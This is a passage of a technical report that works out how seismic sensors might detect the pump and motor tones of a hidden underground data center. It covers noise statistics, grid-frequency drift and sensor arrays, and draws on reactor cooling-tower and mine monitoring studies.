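A steady tone with peak velocity A has a mean squared velocity of A²/2, and all of it falls into one bin, however narrow. Noise with a power spectral density S contributes S/T to the same bin. The ratio of tone power to noise power is therefore

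R = A² T / (2S),

and it grows in proportion to the length of the recording. Put in terms of amplitude, a recording 100 times as long reveals a tone 10 times weaker. Bormann and Wielandt draw the logical conclusion that, given unlimited time, an analyst can extract any sine wave from random noise, no matter how small.

A reasonable requirement for detection is a tone with ten times the noise power in its bin. The necessary time is then

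T = 20 S / A².

For the running example at 1 km, in rock with a Q of 100, A is 0.216 nm/s. With geophone noise, S is 10 (nm/s)² per hertz, so T is 20 × 10 / 0.0468, or about 4,270 seconds. The table lists results for other noise levels and for 10 km, where A is 0.00128 nm/s.

| Noise | S, (nm/s)² per Hz | Time at 1 km | Time at 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian bedrock at 30 Hz, excellent sensor | 0.0015 | Under 1 second | 5 hours |
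| JASON's quiet site, excellent sensor | 0.01 | 4 seconds | 34 hours |
| Geophone self-noise | 10 | 71 minutes | 3.9 years |
| JASON's noisy site | 100 | 12 hours | 39 years |

The times depend strongly on the assumed source and rock. They fall with the square of the force, so a worn rotor that exerts 1,500 N would cut them by a factor of 39, to under 2 minutes at 1 km and 36 days at 10 km with an ordinary geophone. In very sound granite with a Q of 1,000, the last three times in the 10 km column would fall to 7 minutes, 5 days and 7 weeks. Springs under the motor would lengthen all the times.

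### Real tones wander

The formula assumes that the tone stays inside one bin for the whole recording. For a recording of 34 hours, the bin is 8 millionths of a hertz wide, and the motor would have to hold its speed to one part in 3.7 million. Even for the 71-minute recording, it would have to hold its speed to one part in 128,000, which no ordinary induction motor can do.

Part of the wandering comes from the power grid. When consumers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow slightly and the grid's frequency drops. Koymans, Assink and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Assessment of Geophysical Instruments Performance using Electrical Network Frequency Analysis*, say that operators try to limit the deviations to between 10 and 50 millihertz (mHz). A deviation of 50 mHz shifts the rotation tone of a four-pole motor by about 25 mHz.

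The amount of drift differs from grid to grid. Rydin Gorjão, Jumar and colleagues (2020), in *Open data base analysis of scaling and spatio-temporal properties*, recorded the frequency at wall sockets in 12 separate grids. The random disturbances were roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the population served, so small island grids were the least steady. In continental Europe and Britain, the frequency also followed a regular 15-minute pattern, because power plants change their scheduled output at those intervals. Wen, Anvari and colleagues (2023), in *Non-standard power grid frequency statistics in Asia, Australia, and Europe*, measured how long deviations persist. They faded about 250 times as fast in Iceland's grid as in Singapore's.

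Slip adds wandering of its own. At a given load, the slip of an induction motor is roughly proportional to the resistance of the rotor and inversely proportional to the square of the voltage. Take a four-pole motor on a 60 Hz grid with 1.5% slip:

- A 1% change in voltage shifts its tone by about 0.01 Hz.
- A 10% change in load shifts it by about 0.045 Hz.
- Warming the rotor by 50 °C after a start raises its resistance by about a fifth and shifts the tone by 0.09 Hz, after which it settles.

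A variable-speed drive that keeps adjusting the pump can spread the tone over 0.3 Hz, as in the example given earlier.

Once the bins are narrower than the range over which the tone's frequency wanders, narrowing them further removes signal along with noise. The analyst can then cut the recording into pieces short enough for the tone to stay in one bin, compute the power in each piece, and average the powers. This ignores the phase, which is the tone's position in its cycle when a piece begins. The tone adds the same power to every piece, while the noise power fluctuates around its mean. Averaging M pieces reduces those fluctuations by a factor of √M.

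This gain is much slower. Suppose each piece lasts τ seconds and the analyst wants the tone to exceed the mean noise power by four times its remaining fluctuation, which is about as unlikely to happen by chance as a tenfold peak in a single bin. The total time is then

T = (8S / A²)² / τ.

Finding a tone ten times weaker now takes a recording 10,000 times as long, instead of 100 times. With 100-second pieces, the 71 minutes needed at 1 km become 8 hours, and the 12 hours become 34 days. At 10 km, the 34 hours at JASON's quiet site become nine months, and the times with a geophone or at a noisy site become 750,000 years or more. The 4 seconds needed at a quiet site with an excellent sensor do not change, because the tone does not wander noticeably in that time.

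With a single sensor, wandering in the motor's speed therefore rules out most detections at 10 km, but detection at 1 km remains practical with a good sensor or at a quiet site. An inspector who can leave a geophone in place overnight has a fair chance of detecting the motor at 1 km, as long as its speed stays within 0.01 Hz for a minute or two at a time and does not settle at a different value each hour.

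### Following the grid

An analyst can correct for the grid's drift by measuring it separately. The voltage at a wall socket gives the grid's phase, φ, at every moment, and the hum of a transformer on that grid has the phase 2φ plus a constant. The analyst multiplies the seismic recording by cos 2φ and by sin 2φ and averages each product over the whole recording. Anything not in step with the grid averages toward zero. The square root of the sum of the two squared averages is proportional to the hum's amplitude, and the ratio of the averages gives its phase. However much the grid drifts, the noise bandwidth is again about 1/T, so the signal-to-noise ratio again improves at the faster rate as the recording gets longer.

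The US military has worked on this technique. *Counter Underground Facilities*, Duckworth's set of slides on a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, includes a diagram of "coherent signal processing". A magnetic sensor supplies the reference, from which the system generates two 60 Hz signals a quarter of a cycle apart. A line tracker finds the tone in successive spectra and adjusts the filters to it. The slides include no figure for how much this improved detection. A magnetic reference could also work near a site with its own generators, as long as some stray field reaches the sensor. The frequency at a public wall socket would be useless as a reference there.

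Seismic records follow the grid closely enough for this. Koymans and colleagues split data from a Dutch network into 150-second pieces, which they found to be the best compromise between time and frequency resolution, and picked the strongest frequency near 50 Hz in each piece. In one example, the result matched a German grid operator's published frequency with a correlation of about 0.96, which was close enough to reveal clock errors of a second. The reference can come from another town, because Rydin Gorjão and colleagues found that distant places on one grid have almost the same frequency over long periods. The frequencies differ from moment to moment, so recording the reference from a nearby socket is safer when the method relies on phase.

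The method can also help to classify an unknown tone. D'Onofrio and colleagues found a persistent line at about 3.125 Hz in all four of their boreholes and suggest rotating machinery, pumps or ventilation as possible sources. The frequency equals 50 Hz divided by 16, which would fit a synchronous machine. The match could be a coincidence, since such fractions are only 0.2 Hz apart in this range, but comparing the line with the grid's recorded drift would probably show whether it is.

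A grid reference helps less with induction motors. It removes the drift of the rotating field but not the changes in slip, which depend on the voltage and load inside the site. A line tracker can follow those changes only if the tone is visible in segments of the recording short enough to capture them. For a fainter tone, the analyst has to test many possible frequency paths and accept more false alarms. A grid reference therefore helps most with the transformer's hum, which rock absorbs more strongly than a motor's rotation tone.

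### Many sensors

More sensors can replace a longer recording. If an analyst shifts the recordings from N sensors so that the tone lines up and then adds them, the tone's amplitude grows by a factor of N, while noise that is independent between sensors grows by only √N. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by √N in amplitude, or N in power. Bormann and Wielandt give an example from the Gräfenberg array in Germany, where adding 13 recordings revealed a French nuclear test in the Pacific that was not visible in any one of them.

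When a tone wanders, adding sensors helps much more than recording for longer, because the tone wanders in the same way at every sensor. If self-noise dominates, a hundred geophones at about 1 km would raise the running example's tone to 23 times the noise power in a single 100-second recording. One geophone would need 8 hours of recording, split into pieces and averaged, for a comparable result. At 10 km, a hundred excellent sensors at JASON's quiet site would in theory need about 40 minutes instead of nine months. Duckworth contrasts the two approaches as systems with a few high-performance sensors and systems with many tiny ones.

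The √N rule is reliable for self-noise, which is independent in every sensor. It would take about a thousand geophones to match one excellent sensor at a quiet site. Ground noise is different, because neighboring sensors feel some of the same waves. If the noise at any two sensors has an average correlation of c after the shifting, the noise power in the average of N recordings falls by a factor of

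N / (1 + (N − 1) c).

With a hundred sensors and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is only 9 instead of 100, and adding more sensors could never raise it above 10. The hundred sensors would cut the 34 days at JASON's noisy site to about 10 hours rather than a few minutes.

The sensor spacing needed depends on the noise. Bormann and Wielandt state that ground noise usually stays correlated over no more than a few wavelengths, which is several kilometers below 1 Hz but a few tens of meters or less above 50 Hz. Janssens and colleagues found shared noise over longer distances. In the Homestake mine, two seismometers 405 m apart shared a measurable part of their noise up to 20 Hz on 90% of days, and up to 40 Hz on more than half of them. But they had so much data that their test could detect correlations as small as about 3%, so the shared noise may not hurt a small array much. Shared noise from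 one strong source, such as a nearby road, is worse. If it arrives from a different direction than the tone, the analyst can choose the time shifts between recordings so that it partly cancels.

Aligning the tone across sensors is also difficult. At 30 Hz in hard rock, the wavelength is 100 m, and scattering changes the wave's phase in ways that no simple map predicts. If the source's position is only roughly known, the analyst has to try many sets of shifts. The estimate of 40 minutes at 10 km assumes that one set fits all hundred sensors, which no test on a weak 30 Hz source has shown.

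### Electrical pickup

A sensor connected to mains power can record a 50 or 60 Hz signal without ground motion, because magnetic fields from nearby wires induce a voltage in its coil or cable. Transformers and power supplies in the recording equipment also vibrate, typically at twice the grid frequency. These signals follow the grid frequency exactly, so a method for detecting tones locked to the grid will find and strengthen them.

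Koymans and colleagues looked for the source of the 50 Hz signal in their Dutch stations. In the surface accelerometers, the motion lined up with the long side of each instrument's cabinet, which suggests that a humming power supply on the cabinet wall was shaking it. In boreholes, the signal did not weaken between depths of 50 and 200 m, and its direction varied unpredictably between geophones. They suspect that the cables picked it up at the surface. Battery-powered geophones recorded the signal near towns and power lines but not in forests and fields.

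Pickup can also appear at a misleading frequency. At one Norwegian site, Bungum found a strong peak at 12.5 Hz and traced it to a 50 Hz power line beside the sensor's cable. The frequency fits an effect called aliasing, because the recorder took 62.5 samples a second, and at that rate a 50 Hz signal looks the same as one at 62.5 − 50 = 12.5 Hz. An eight-pole motor on a 50 Hz grid turns almost 12.5 times a second, so a careless analyst might have mistaken the peak for a pump.

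To limit false tones, the sensors should run on batteries, far from power lines, with a filter that removes frequencies too high for the sampling rate. One channel can have a resistor in place of the geophone, so that any tone it records is electrical. An array also helps identify electrical pickup, because a seismic wave crosses the array at the speed of waves in rock, whereas pickup from a common source reaches all the sensors practically at once. A motor's rotation tone is easier to trust than a transformer's hum, because slip keeps it away from exact fractions of the grid frequency.

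### False alarms

Random noise sometimes produces a peak that looks like a tone. The chance that noise power in a single bin exceeds x times its mean is e^(−x). For the tenfold threshold, that is one in 22,000, a small risk if the analyst looks at one frequency chosen in advance.

A 71-minute recording has about 636,000 frequency bins between 1 and 150 Hz, so noise alone would produce about 29 false tones in a search of that whole range. If the analyst looks only for a four-pole motor, between 29.4 and 29.8 Hz, the search covers 1,700 bins and the expected number of false tones falls to 0.08.

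Raising the threshold solves the problem with a fairly modest increase in recording time, because the chance of a false alarm falls exponentially as the threshold rises. A threshold of 18 times the mean noise power reduces the expected number of false alarms in the full search to 0.01 and requires 1.8 times the recording time if the tone holds its frequency. If the analyst also tests a thousand possible frequency paths, the threshold has to rise to about 25. Some margin is advisable in any case, because noise can weaken a tone as well as strengthen it, and a tone with exactly ten times the noise power passes a tenfold threshold only about 55% of the time.

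This arithmetic applies to purely random noise, and real ground noise often isn't purely random. *Characterization of the seismic environment at the Sanford Underground Laboratory, South Dakota* found that noise at the laboratory behaved like a steady random process only between 0.1 and 4 Hz, even at quiet times, and that ventilation caused wandering lines near 5 and 10 Hz. In Norway, Bungum found that human noise above 10 Hz consisted more often of narrow lines from a few nearby sources than of a broad rumble. A higher threshold does not remove such lines, because they are real tones from machines. A second recording made farther from the suspected site can help identify them, since a tone that is stronger there probably comes from another source.

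## What sensors record beside working plants

The closest published equivalent to a vibration test on a data center's cooling plant was at the High Flux Isotope Reactor, a research reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The reactor runs at 85 MW for about 25 days at a time and releases its heat through a cooling tower with fans and pumps. About 65,000 H100s would give off as much heat, by Scher and Thiergart's figures. The US National Nuclear Security Administration funded much of the work because an inspector may want to check from outside whether a reactor is running as declared.

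### Fans and pumps switched on one at a time

For *Seismo-acoustic Characteristics of HFIR Cooling Tower Fans and Pumps* (2021), Chai, Maceira and Marcillo had a log of which machines were running and how fast, so they could match each change in the recordings to a cause. Four fans, A to D, sit on top of the cooling tower. Fans A and B run at half or full speed, while the speed of C and D can be varied continuously. Three pumps on the tower's west side circulate the cooling water.

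The operators ran the fans one at a time at several speeds on December 6, 2019, and ran two together on June 5, 2020. A permanent station about 50 m from the tower recorded both tests with a geophone and three infrasound sensors. The team set out 24 temporary seismic sensors for another fan test on February 10, 2021, and a pump test the next day. The farthest sensor was about 120 m from the center of the tower.

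The analysis split the recordings into 10-second windows and averaged their spectra over each period in which the machines ran unchanged. It then removed the background by subtracting the spectrum from just before or after the test, when the tested machines were off.

### Fan tones in the ground and in the air

Above half speed, the fans clearly raised the energy in the ground and the air, and higher speeds raised it more. The table shows the tones of fan C at 80% speed in the June 2020 test. The last column is an original interpretation.

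| Tone | In the ground | In the air | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 Hz | No | Yes | Unclear |
| 17.0 Hz | No | Yes | Blade-pass frequency |
| 23.6 Hz | Yes | No | Rotation of the motor |
| 33.9, 67.9, 84.8, 118.8, 135.7 and 203.6 Hz | No | Yes | Harmonics of the blade-pass frequency |
| 36.1 Hz | No | Yes | Unclear |
| 101.8 and 152.7 Hz | Yes | Yes | 6th and 9th multiples of the blade-pass frequency |

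Nine of the eleven tones in the air are whole-number multiples of 16.97 Hz, to within rounding. Fan C's motor frequency can be calculated from measurements on the two-speed fans, for which *An Assessment of Persistent Acoustic Monitoring of a Nuclear Reactor* (Cárdenas, Takazawa and colleagues, 2023) lists a motor frequency of 15.0 Hz and a blade-pass frequency of 10.8 Hz at half speed. If fan C has the same gearbox and number of blades, a blade-pass frequency of 16.97 Hz implies a motor frequency of 23.6 Hz, which matches the tone in the ground.

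This is good evidence that a motor's rotation tone, like the one in the running example, can travel at least 50 m through the ground. The tones at 101.8 and 152.7 Hz are weaker evidence because they were also in the air, and that sound may have shaken the soil beside the geophone.

Eaton, Cárdenas and colleagues (2022), in *An algorithmic approach to predicting mechanical draft cooling tower fan speeds*, used the same relation between motor and blades in software that calculates fan speeds from infrasound. The calculated speeds agreed well with the true speeds at Oak Ridge and at a second reactor, in Idaho, but someone first had to identify the gearbox ratio by hand.

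When two fans ran together, their spectra added. Chai and colleagues subtracted one fan's spectrum from the pair's, and the remainder roughly matched the other fan's. An analyst can therefore separate machines that run at different speeds, at least when the analyst has a recording of one of them alone.

A fan's spectrum also stayed recognizable over time. The sound spectra from the December 2019 test resembled those at the start of three reactor cycles in the following eight weeks, with the best matches for fans C and D at full speed. (The paper contradicts itself about which of the two matched which cycle.)

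The spectrum changed from place to place, however, so a recording from one spot is a poor template for another, even within the same site. The same fan at the same speed produced noticeably different sets of tones at two of the temporary stations, one 45 m north of the tower's center and the other 104 m to the southwest, although in most cases the sets had some tones in common. Tones from fans C and D were stronger at the northern station, and those from A and B at the southwestern one, because each pair was closer to that station.

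### Pumps without clear lines

All 24 temporary stations also recorded the three cooling-tower pumps, but the pumps produced mostly broadband energy instead of distinct lines. This energy lay between 5 and 50 Hz at the station 104 m away and reached 150 Hz at the one 45 m away. Soft ground could explain the difference, since it absorbs high frequencies quickly.

*Seismo-Acoustic Signatures of Operational Events at Industrial Facilities* (Maceira and Marcillo, 2018) attributes tones at such sites to rotating parts and broadband noise to vibrating structures and moving fluid. If that is true here, the water and pipework shook the ground more than the pumps' shafts did.

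This is the most discouraging Oak Ridge result for detecting a buried data center. Even a site beside a fjord needs pumps, and the detection times in the previous section assume that a pump's motor makes a steady tone. A longer recording helps far less in detecting broadband energy than in detecting a steady tone.

The test does not rule out a weaker line beneath the broadband energy. A single spectrum of a pump's whole run, about 10 minutes, would have bins 60 times narrower than those of a 10-second window, so a perfectly steady line would stand 18 dB higher above the broadband energy.

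Two more pumps, which cool the reactor's pool, stand inside the main building. They also ran for about 10 minutes each, but none of the seismic sensors showed a trace of them. The building may have weakened their vibration, or the pumps may be small. Distance could also have contributed, because the coordinates in Cárdenas and colleagues put the center of the reactor hall about 110 m from the tower's northeast corner. Chai and colleagues do not give the pumps' power or describe their mounts, so the cause remains uncertain. The result does show that an ordinary indoor pump can go undetected by two dozen sensors roughly 100 m away, at least in a simple analysis of 10-second windows.

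### Locating a pump

Chai and colleagues used the strength of the signal to estimate a pump's location. Seismologists usually locate an earthquake from the times at which its waves reach different stations, but a pump that runs continuously produces no sharp arrival to time. The team divided the site into squares 1 m across and calculated how strong the vibration from a source in each square should be at every station. The squares whose calculated values best matched the measurements formed a half-ring about 5 m wide, with a radius of about 15 m, centered on the station with the strongest signal. The half-ring included the pump's true position.

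The ring shape means that the method gave the source's distance from the nearest station but not its direction, because few sensors stood to the northwest. In *Locating Operational Events of the Cooling Tower of a Nuclear Reactor*, Chai, Marcillo and colleagues (2023) added the direction of ground motion to the analysis. This helped narrow down the source, though the resolution was still imperfect.

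This method needs sensors very close to the source. A sensor 15 m from a pump receives a much stronger signal than one 60 m away, so the difference is easy to measure. Between sensors 1,000 and 1,100 m from a pump, spreading would change the amplitude by only about 10%. Local geology can change it far more than that, as it did at a few of the Helsinki stations.

### Signals that followed the reactor

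In other Oak Ridge studies, the machines ran on their normal schedule. Gammans, Maceira and colleagues (2020), in *The Local Seismoacoustic Wavefield of a Research Nuclear Reactor*, recorded a full reactor cycle over 60 days at one station inside the facility's fence. The total seismic and acoustic energy closely followed the reactor's power. A tone at about 21.4 Hz, with several harmonics, appeared in both the ground and the air as the reactor reached 90% of full power.

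The tone comes from the two-speed fans rather than the reactor. At half speed their blade-pass frequency is 10.8 Hz, so at full speed it should be just under 21.6 Hz because of slightly greater slip. Cárdenas and colleagues found the tone again in four later cycles, using smartphones in weatherproof boxes 69, 101 and 914 m from the tower. During one of those cycles the sound dipped briefly while the reactor stayed at full power, and within two minutes the operators logged a fan trip. At the end of another cycle, the sound continued for about 10 minutes after the reactor shut down.

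The phone at 914 m stood on a ridge overlooking the tower, and low-frequency noise, probably from wind, hid the fans in its overall sound level. The analysts therefore kept only narrow bands around 21.4 Hz and its harmonics and summed their energy. This sum followed the reactor's power much better than the overall level did. This is the longest distance in the Oak Ridge work described here, but the phone recorded sound in open air, which is weak evidence about vibration in the ground.

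The result is also selective, because *An Assessment of Persistent Acoustic Monitoring of a Nuclear Reactor* reports on only three of the phones that were in place. A referee asked in the published reviews what the others, seven by the referee's count, had recorded. In one of the four shutdowns, the sound at all three phones seemed unrelated to the reactor's power, possibly because of fan problems in the preceding days.

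The fan tone's frequency also varied. It was 21.38 to 21.40 Hz at five of the eight start-ups and shutdowns, and 21.14 to 21.18 Hz at the other three. The paper suggests temperature changes as a cause, but two fans with slightly different slip would also produce two groups of values. Either way, the difference is about 0.25 Hz, or 25 of the 0.01 Hz bins used in the previous section, so an analyst could not simply combine recordings from different months at one fixed frequency.

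Parikh, Flynn and colleagues (2019) report in *Monitoring a Nuclear Research Reactor with Traditional and Non-Traditional Vibration Measurements* that optical fiber on the ground, used for distributed acoustic sensing, also detected several of the reactor's start-ups. They caution that the fiber responds to an unknown mixture of ground vibration and airborne sound and is more sensitive to its surroundings than ordinary sensors.

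### Detecting changes without knowing the machines

A simple way to monitor a plant is to compare each new spectrum with a typical one and flag large differences. Guenaga, Chai and colleagues, in *Seismically Detecting Nuclear Reactor Operations*, applied this method to seismic data from the permanent station about 50 m from the tower. According to Chai and colleagues, it identified at least 19 distinct operations in 11 months of recordings. This count does not measure the method's accuracy, and the team needed the facility's records to determine what each operation was.

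Other researchers have used software to group signals by similarity, without giving it examples of what to look for. In *Exploring Continuous Seismic Data at an Industry Facility Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Chai, Marcillo and colleagues (2025) applied this method to more than 1,400 hours of data from two stations at an industrial site in Texas. The software found five groups of signals at one station and seven at the other. The researchers recognized background noise, and they recognized vehicle traffic because it matched the site's working hours, but the sources of some groups were unknown. They could not calculate the software's accuracy because the data had no labels.

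Thomas (2025) combined the two approaches at a station in a busy urban and industrial area, first flagging unusual signals and then grouping them. In two years of data, Thomas found four types of event, including quarry blasts and one type of machine being switched on.

These methods work best on events that start and stop. A data center's pumps may run unchanged for months, and a detector that takes its baseline spectrum from recordings made during that time will treat the pumps as background. It might register a pump failure or a switch to a spare, but it could not identify the cause of the change.

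### Learning from on and off records

*Monitoring Operational States of a Nuclear Reactor Using Seismoacoustic Signatures* (2022) reports the best-known accuracy figure from Oak Ridge, 98% for distinguishing whether the reactor was on or off. The researchers trained software on examples from the permanent station 50 m away, each labeled with the reactor's true state. They split the data into five parts and tested the software on each part after training it on the other four. Accuracy was lower for transitions between on and off and for five power levels from 10% to 90%, with a minimum of 66%.

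Combining ground and air data worked best, and the seismic data contributed more. The difficulty with power levels is understandable, since the sensors detect the cooling machinery, which responds to the weather as well as to power level. Cárdenas and colleagues note that in the earlier 60-day recording, the 21.4 Hz tone dropped to 18 Hz when changes in air temperature altered how the fans ran.

Training of this kind requires a log from someone inside the plant and recordings of the plant both running and stopped. A research reactor shuts down after every cycle of about 25 days, but a data center is meant to run continuously. An inspector outside a suspected buried site would have neither a log nor a recording of the machines stopped to subtract as background. A treaty could let inspectors ask the operator of a declared site to switch machines off one at a time, as at Oak Ridge, but that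 would not help them identify a hidden site.

The machines and the sensor's surroundings also have to stay the same. The Seismological Society of America's *Nuclear Reactor Power Levels Can Be Monitored Using Seismic, Acoustic Data* (2022) mentions a noisy pump that ran while the reactor was off. The vibration disappeared when the operators replaced the pump, so software that had learned to associate that noise with "off" would have lost a useful indicator.

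A detector for a truck door at the reactor building shows how quickly performance can drop. In *Persistent Acoustic Sensing for Monitoring A Reactor Facility*, Cardenas, Krebs and colleagues (2021) had the door opened and closed three times, which produced a sound peak at 360 Hz. They tuned a detector to that peak using a phone just around the corner from the door, and it detected all six movements. On recordings from the day before, it detected the door closing behind a departing truck but missed the door opening because of noise near the peak. On a later date, it gave 26 false alarms within an hour.

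*Using machine learning to automate seismoacoustic process monitoring* (2026) describes an experiment at Idaho National Laboratory with three sensors near machines that chop up spent nuclear fuel. When the best software was tested on the sensor that had supplied its training data, 93% of its detections were correct and it found 92% of the real events. On data from other sensors near the same type of equipment, only 53 to 69% of detections were correct, and it found 53 to 86% of events. The study included a method designed to help software adapt to new sensors, so a naive approach does not fully explain the drop. There is no reason to expect better results for a different building in a different country with no labeled data.

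### From 100 meters to 1 kilometer

In *Characterization of Seismic Signals from Air Filtration Systems in a Nuclear Facility*, Marcillo, Maceira and colleagues recorded air filtration units at a Texas facility from a few hundred meters away, the longest seismic distance among these studies. Their initial results show spectral lines below 50 Hz and broadband energy between 200 and 400 Hz, but include no accuracy figure. Soil would absorb almost all vibration at 200 Hz or more over that distance, so the broadband energy probably traveled through the air or through much firmer ground. The lines below 50 Hz are more relevant to a buried site because they are in the range of motor rotation tones.

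The Oak Ridge results cannot simply be extended to 1 km, because the loss depends heavily on the ground. The table shows how many times weaker fan C's three ground tones would be at 1 km than at 100 m if they traveled as body waves. It uses the formulas and rock properties from the section on how tones weaken.

| Tone | Hard rock (Q = 100) | Weathered rock (Q = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 23.6 Hz | 12 | 44 |
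| 101.8 Hz | 26 | 6,000 |
| 152.7 Hz | 42 | 150,000 |

Soil would completely absorb even the 23.6 Hz tone. An analyst might still recover it in hard rock, but by the rules in the previous section, this would take about 150 times as much recording time if the tone's frequency is perfectly steady and about 20,000 times as much if it wanders.

The background also matters more at 1 km. Near the tower, the fans and pumps were among the strongest sources of vibration, but the seismic records from December 2019 still contained two disturbances that matched nothing in the fan test log and did not appear in the sound recordings. A kilometer away, the plant's signal is at least 12 times weaker, and a road or another factory may be closer to the sensor than the plant is.

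## Recordings of machinery that is underground

The fans and pumps at Oak Ridge were at ground level, and their vibration reached the sensors through soil and air. A hidden data center's machines would sit on rock, perhaps hundreds of meters underground. Most published recordings of underground machinery come from tunnels, mines and planned nuclear waste repositories, where researchers mainly aimed to detect digging. Digging shakes rock far more than pumping does, so much of this evidence applies to building a hidden site, and only some to running it.

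### Tunnel-boring machines

Happer and colleagues expect the strongest source of vibration at an underground site to be a tunnel-boring machine, which presses a rotating head full of steel cutters against the rock. They reproduce a recording made in March 1995 by a geophone at the top of a test well while a boring machine worked about 50 m below. The machine was 3.4 m in diameter and ran at 1 MW. It moved the ground by several microns at frequencies below 100 Hz.

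That is about three times the power of the 300 kW motor in the running example, but at the same distance in hard rock the motor would move the surface by only about 0.03 nanometers. This is roughly 100,000 times less, because a boring machine uses its power to break rock, while almost none of a motor's power reaches the floor.

People living above a tunnel-boring machine can notice it. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Sound Transit Tunneling Noise* describes machines working 30 to 60 m under a residential part of Seattle. They advanced 15 to 30 m a day, and trains behind them delivered sections of tunnel wall. After widespread complaints, the network installed a seismometer and confirmed the noise. People begin to feel vibration at very roughly 100,000 nm/s. The example motor would produce about 6 nm/s at 50 m, which is far too weak for people living above a buried pump to feel.

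The United States ran a more deliberate test in 1996 at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, then the planned site of its nuclear waste repository. *Seismic monitoring of the Yucca Mountain facility* (Garbin) describes an attempt to detect, identify and locate a tunnel boring machine with three recording stations. The machine was 7.6 m in diameter (Morris and Hansmire, 1995, *TBM Tunneling on the Yucca Mountain Project*). Seismologists already had good methods for blasts, which produce a sharp pulse, but a boring machine produces a long rumble with no clear beginning.

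The detection software compared the average signal over a short time with the average over a longer time, a standard way to detect the start of a signal. Garbin found the direction of the source by measuring how the waves crossed an array of sensors and, at a station with a single three-component sensor, which way the ground moved horizontally. The timing of the signal identified the machine. Boring machines of this type usually stop every meter or two to move their grips forward, which would give a recognizable pattern.

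Neither the detection method nor the identification method would work well for a data center. Like the change detectors at Oak Ridge, the software would miss a pump that runs continuously, and an analyst could not identify such a pump by its work cycle because it has none. The analyst would have to rely on the narrow lines in the pump's spectrum, which the Yucca Mountain trial did not use.

### Listening to mines from the surface

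A working mine has many machines, some of them on the surface. *Seismic noise analyses help identify potential hazards at mine sites* describes a study that separated the signals of mining from background noise, using a month of data from 17 geophones above a longwall coal mine. In longwall mining, a machine shears coal off a long underground face and a conveyor carries it away. The operators were interested in safety, since a cleaner record makes it easier to follow small rock movements and check the mine's condition.

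Oak Ridge has studied a more relevant case, an active limestone mine at Pleasant Gap, Pennsylvania. *STILGAR Seismic Array Data* (Cunningham, Maceira and colleagues, 2025) describes two campaigns there in 2023, each with 80 to 100 stations placed 100 to 400 m apart for about four weeks. Happer and colleagues recommend spacing stations less than 400 to 1,200 m apart in rock, so this array was dense enough for the highest frequencies they considered useful.

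*Detecting Subsurface Mining Activity using Cross-Correlation and Local Surface Arrays* combines data from Pleasant Gap with a month of recordings by 15 instruments above a salt mine in Utah to test how well the sensors can identify and locate different human activities below. Cross-correlation slides one station's recording past another's until the two match best. The time shift shows how much later the vibration reached the second station, and shifts from many pairs can be used to locate the source. The method is ambiguous for a pure tone, because the recordings match again after every full cycle, which is every 100 m of travel for a 30 Hz shear wave in hard rock.

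The abstract calls detection of underground activity from the surface "a challenging task", and it concerns a mine with blasting, drilling and heavy vehicles.

Locating a source also requires knowing the wave speed in the rock. ORNL's *STILGAR*, a report on the structure of the Pleasant Gap mine, used the arrival times of the mine's blasts to map compressional-wave speed. It then used continuing human activity to locate sources of noise on the surface and in the mine. An inspector at a hidden site might have no blasts to calibrate with once construction has ended.

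The main difficulty is telling underground machinery from machinery on the surface. Happer and colleagues note that sensors on the ground fix a source's horizontal position more reliably than its depth. A pump in a cavern and a pump in a shed directly above it would therefore look similar on a map. Sending an inspector to look for the shed may well be the best way to tell which it is.

### Surface geophones and underground fiber

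Oak Ridge is also comparing two types of sensor for guarding nuclear waste repositories. *SEISMIC MONITORING OF UNDERGROUND VIBRATION*, by Cunningham, Marcillo and Maceira, uses the surface recordings from Pleasant Gap and distributed acoustic sensing recordings from an optical fiber in the former gold mine that houses the Sanford Underground Research Facility in South Dakota. Both data sets come with a log of what people in the mine were doing.

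*Mid-Year Report*, by Cunningham, Marcillo and Maceira, describes the project's first catalog of underground events from both sensors, produced in April 2025. Their software tracks the power spectral density over time to find anomalies. This method suits a repository, where the concern is someone starting to dig in a place that should be quiet, but it suits a data center much less, for the same reason as at Yucca Mountain.

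The two data sets also come from different mines, with different rock and machinery, so any difference in how many events the fiber and the geophones detect could be due to the mines rather than the sensors. Placing a fiber inside a mine also requires the owner's consent. A treaty could provide for that at a declared site, but only the surface measurements are applicable to a hidden one.

### Gorleben

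The most detailed measurements come from Gorleben in northern Germany, where engineers dug an exploratory mine into a salt dome to test whether it could hold nuclear waste. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, so the International Atomic Energy Agency would want to know if anyone dug back into a closed repository. *Seismic monitoring of an Underground Repository in Salt* (Altmann, 2013) reports seven weeks of recordings made in 2011 to help detect such digging. The recordings covered nearly every source of vibration in the mine.

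Altmann bolted geophones to the tunnel walls at a depth of 840 m and placed others near the surface, about 1.1 km from the sources. For each of 14 sources, Altmann fitted a power law to the signal strength at different distances and used it to estimate the strength at 100 m. The table gives nine of these estimates. Each is a peak-to-peak value, the difference between the lowest and highest velocity, which for these irregular signals is about eight times the root-mean-square (rms) value.

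| Source | Velocity at 100 m, µm/s | Exponent of decay | Distances behind the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast | 100,000 | −2.2 | 139–1,184 m |
| Grader with vibrating plates | 160 | −1.9 | 18–569 m |
| Heavy loader | 71 | −0.6 | 13–45 m |
| 5 kg sledgehammer | 67 | −1.5 | 7–178 m |
| Scaler (scrapes loose salt off walls), engine only | 20 | −1.1 | 11–182 m |
| Large-hole drilling rig | 18 | −0.8 | 18–99 m |
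| Hoist platform | 12 | −1.7 | 18–173 m |
| Hand-held pick hammer | 5.1 | −1.3 | 8–460 m |
| Chain saw, 3 kW | 0.41 | −2.0 | 15–43 m |

None of the 14 sources is a pump or a ventilation fan. The example motor would produce about 0.005 µm/s peak to peak at 100 m in this salt, by the formula for uniform rock. Even the chain saw's signal is about 80 times stronger, partly because Altmann counted only the saw's vibration above 1,000 Hz, and a given force moves the ground 33 times faster at 1,000 Hz than at 30 Hz. Rock absorbs high frequencies more strongly, so that advantage would disappear with distance.

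#### A source of known force

The grader is especially useful because its known force allows a rough check of the formula behind the running example, which so far has rested on theory. Its three plates each pound the floor 60 times a second with a force of 60,000 N. The geometry also suits the check, because a vertical force sends its strongest shear waves out horizontally, along the tunnels where Altmann measured vertical motion.

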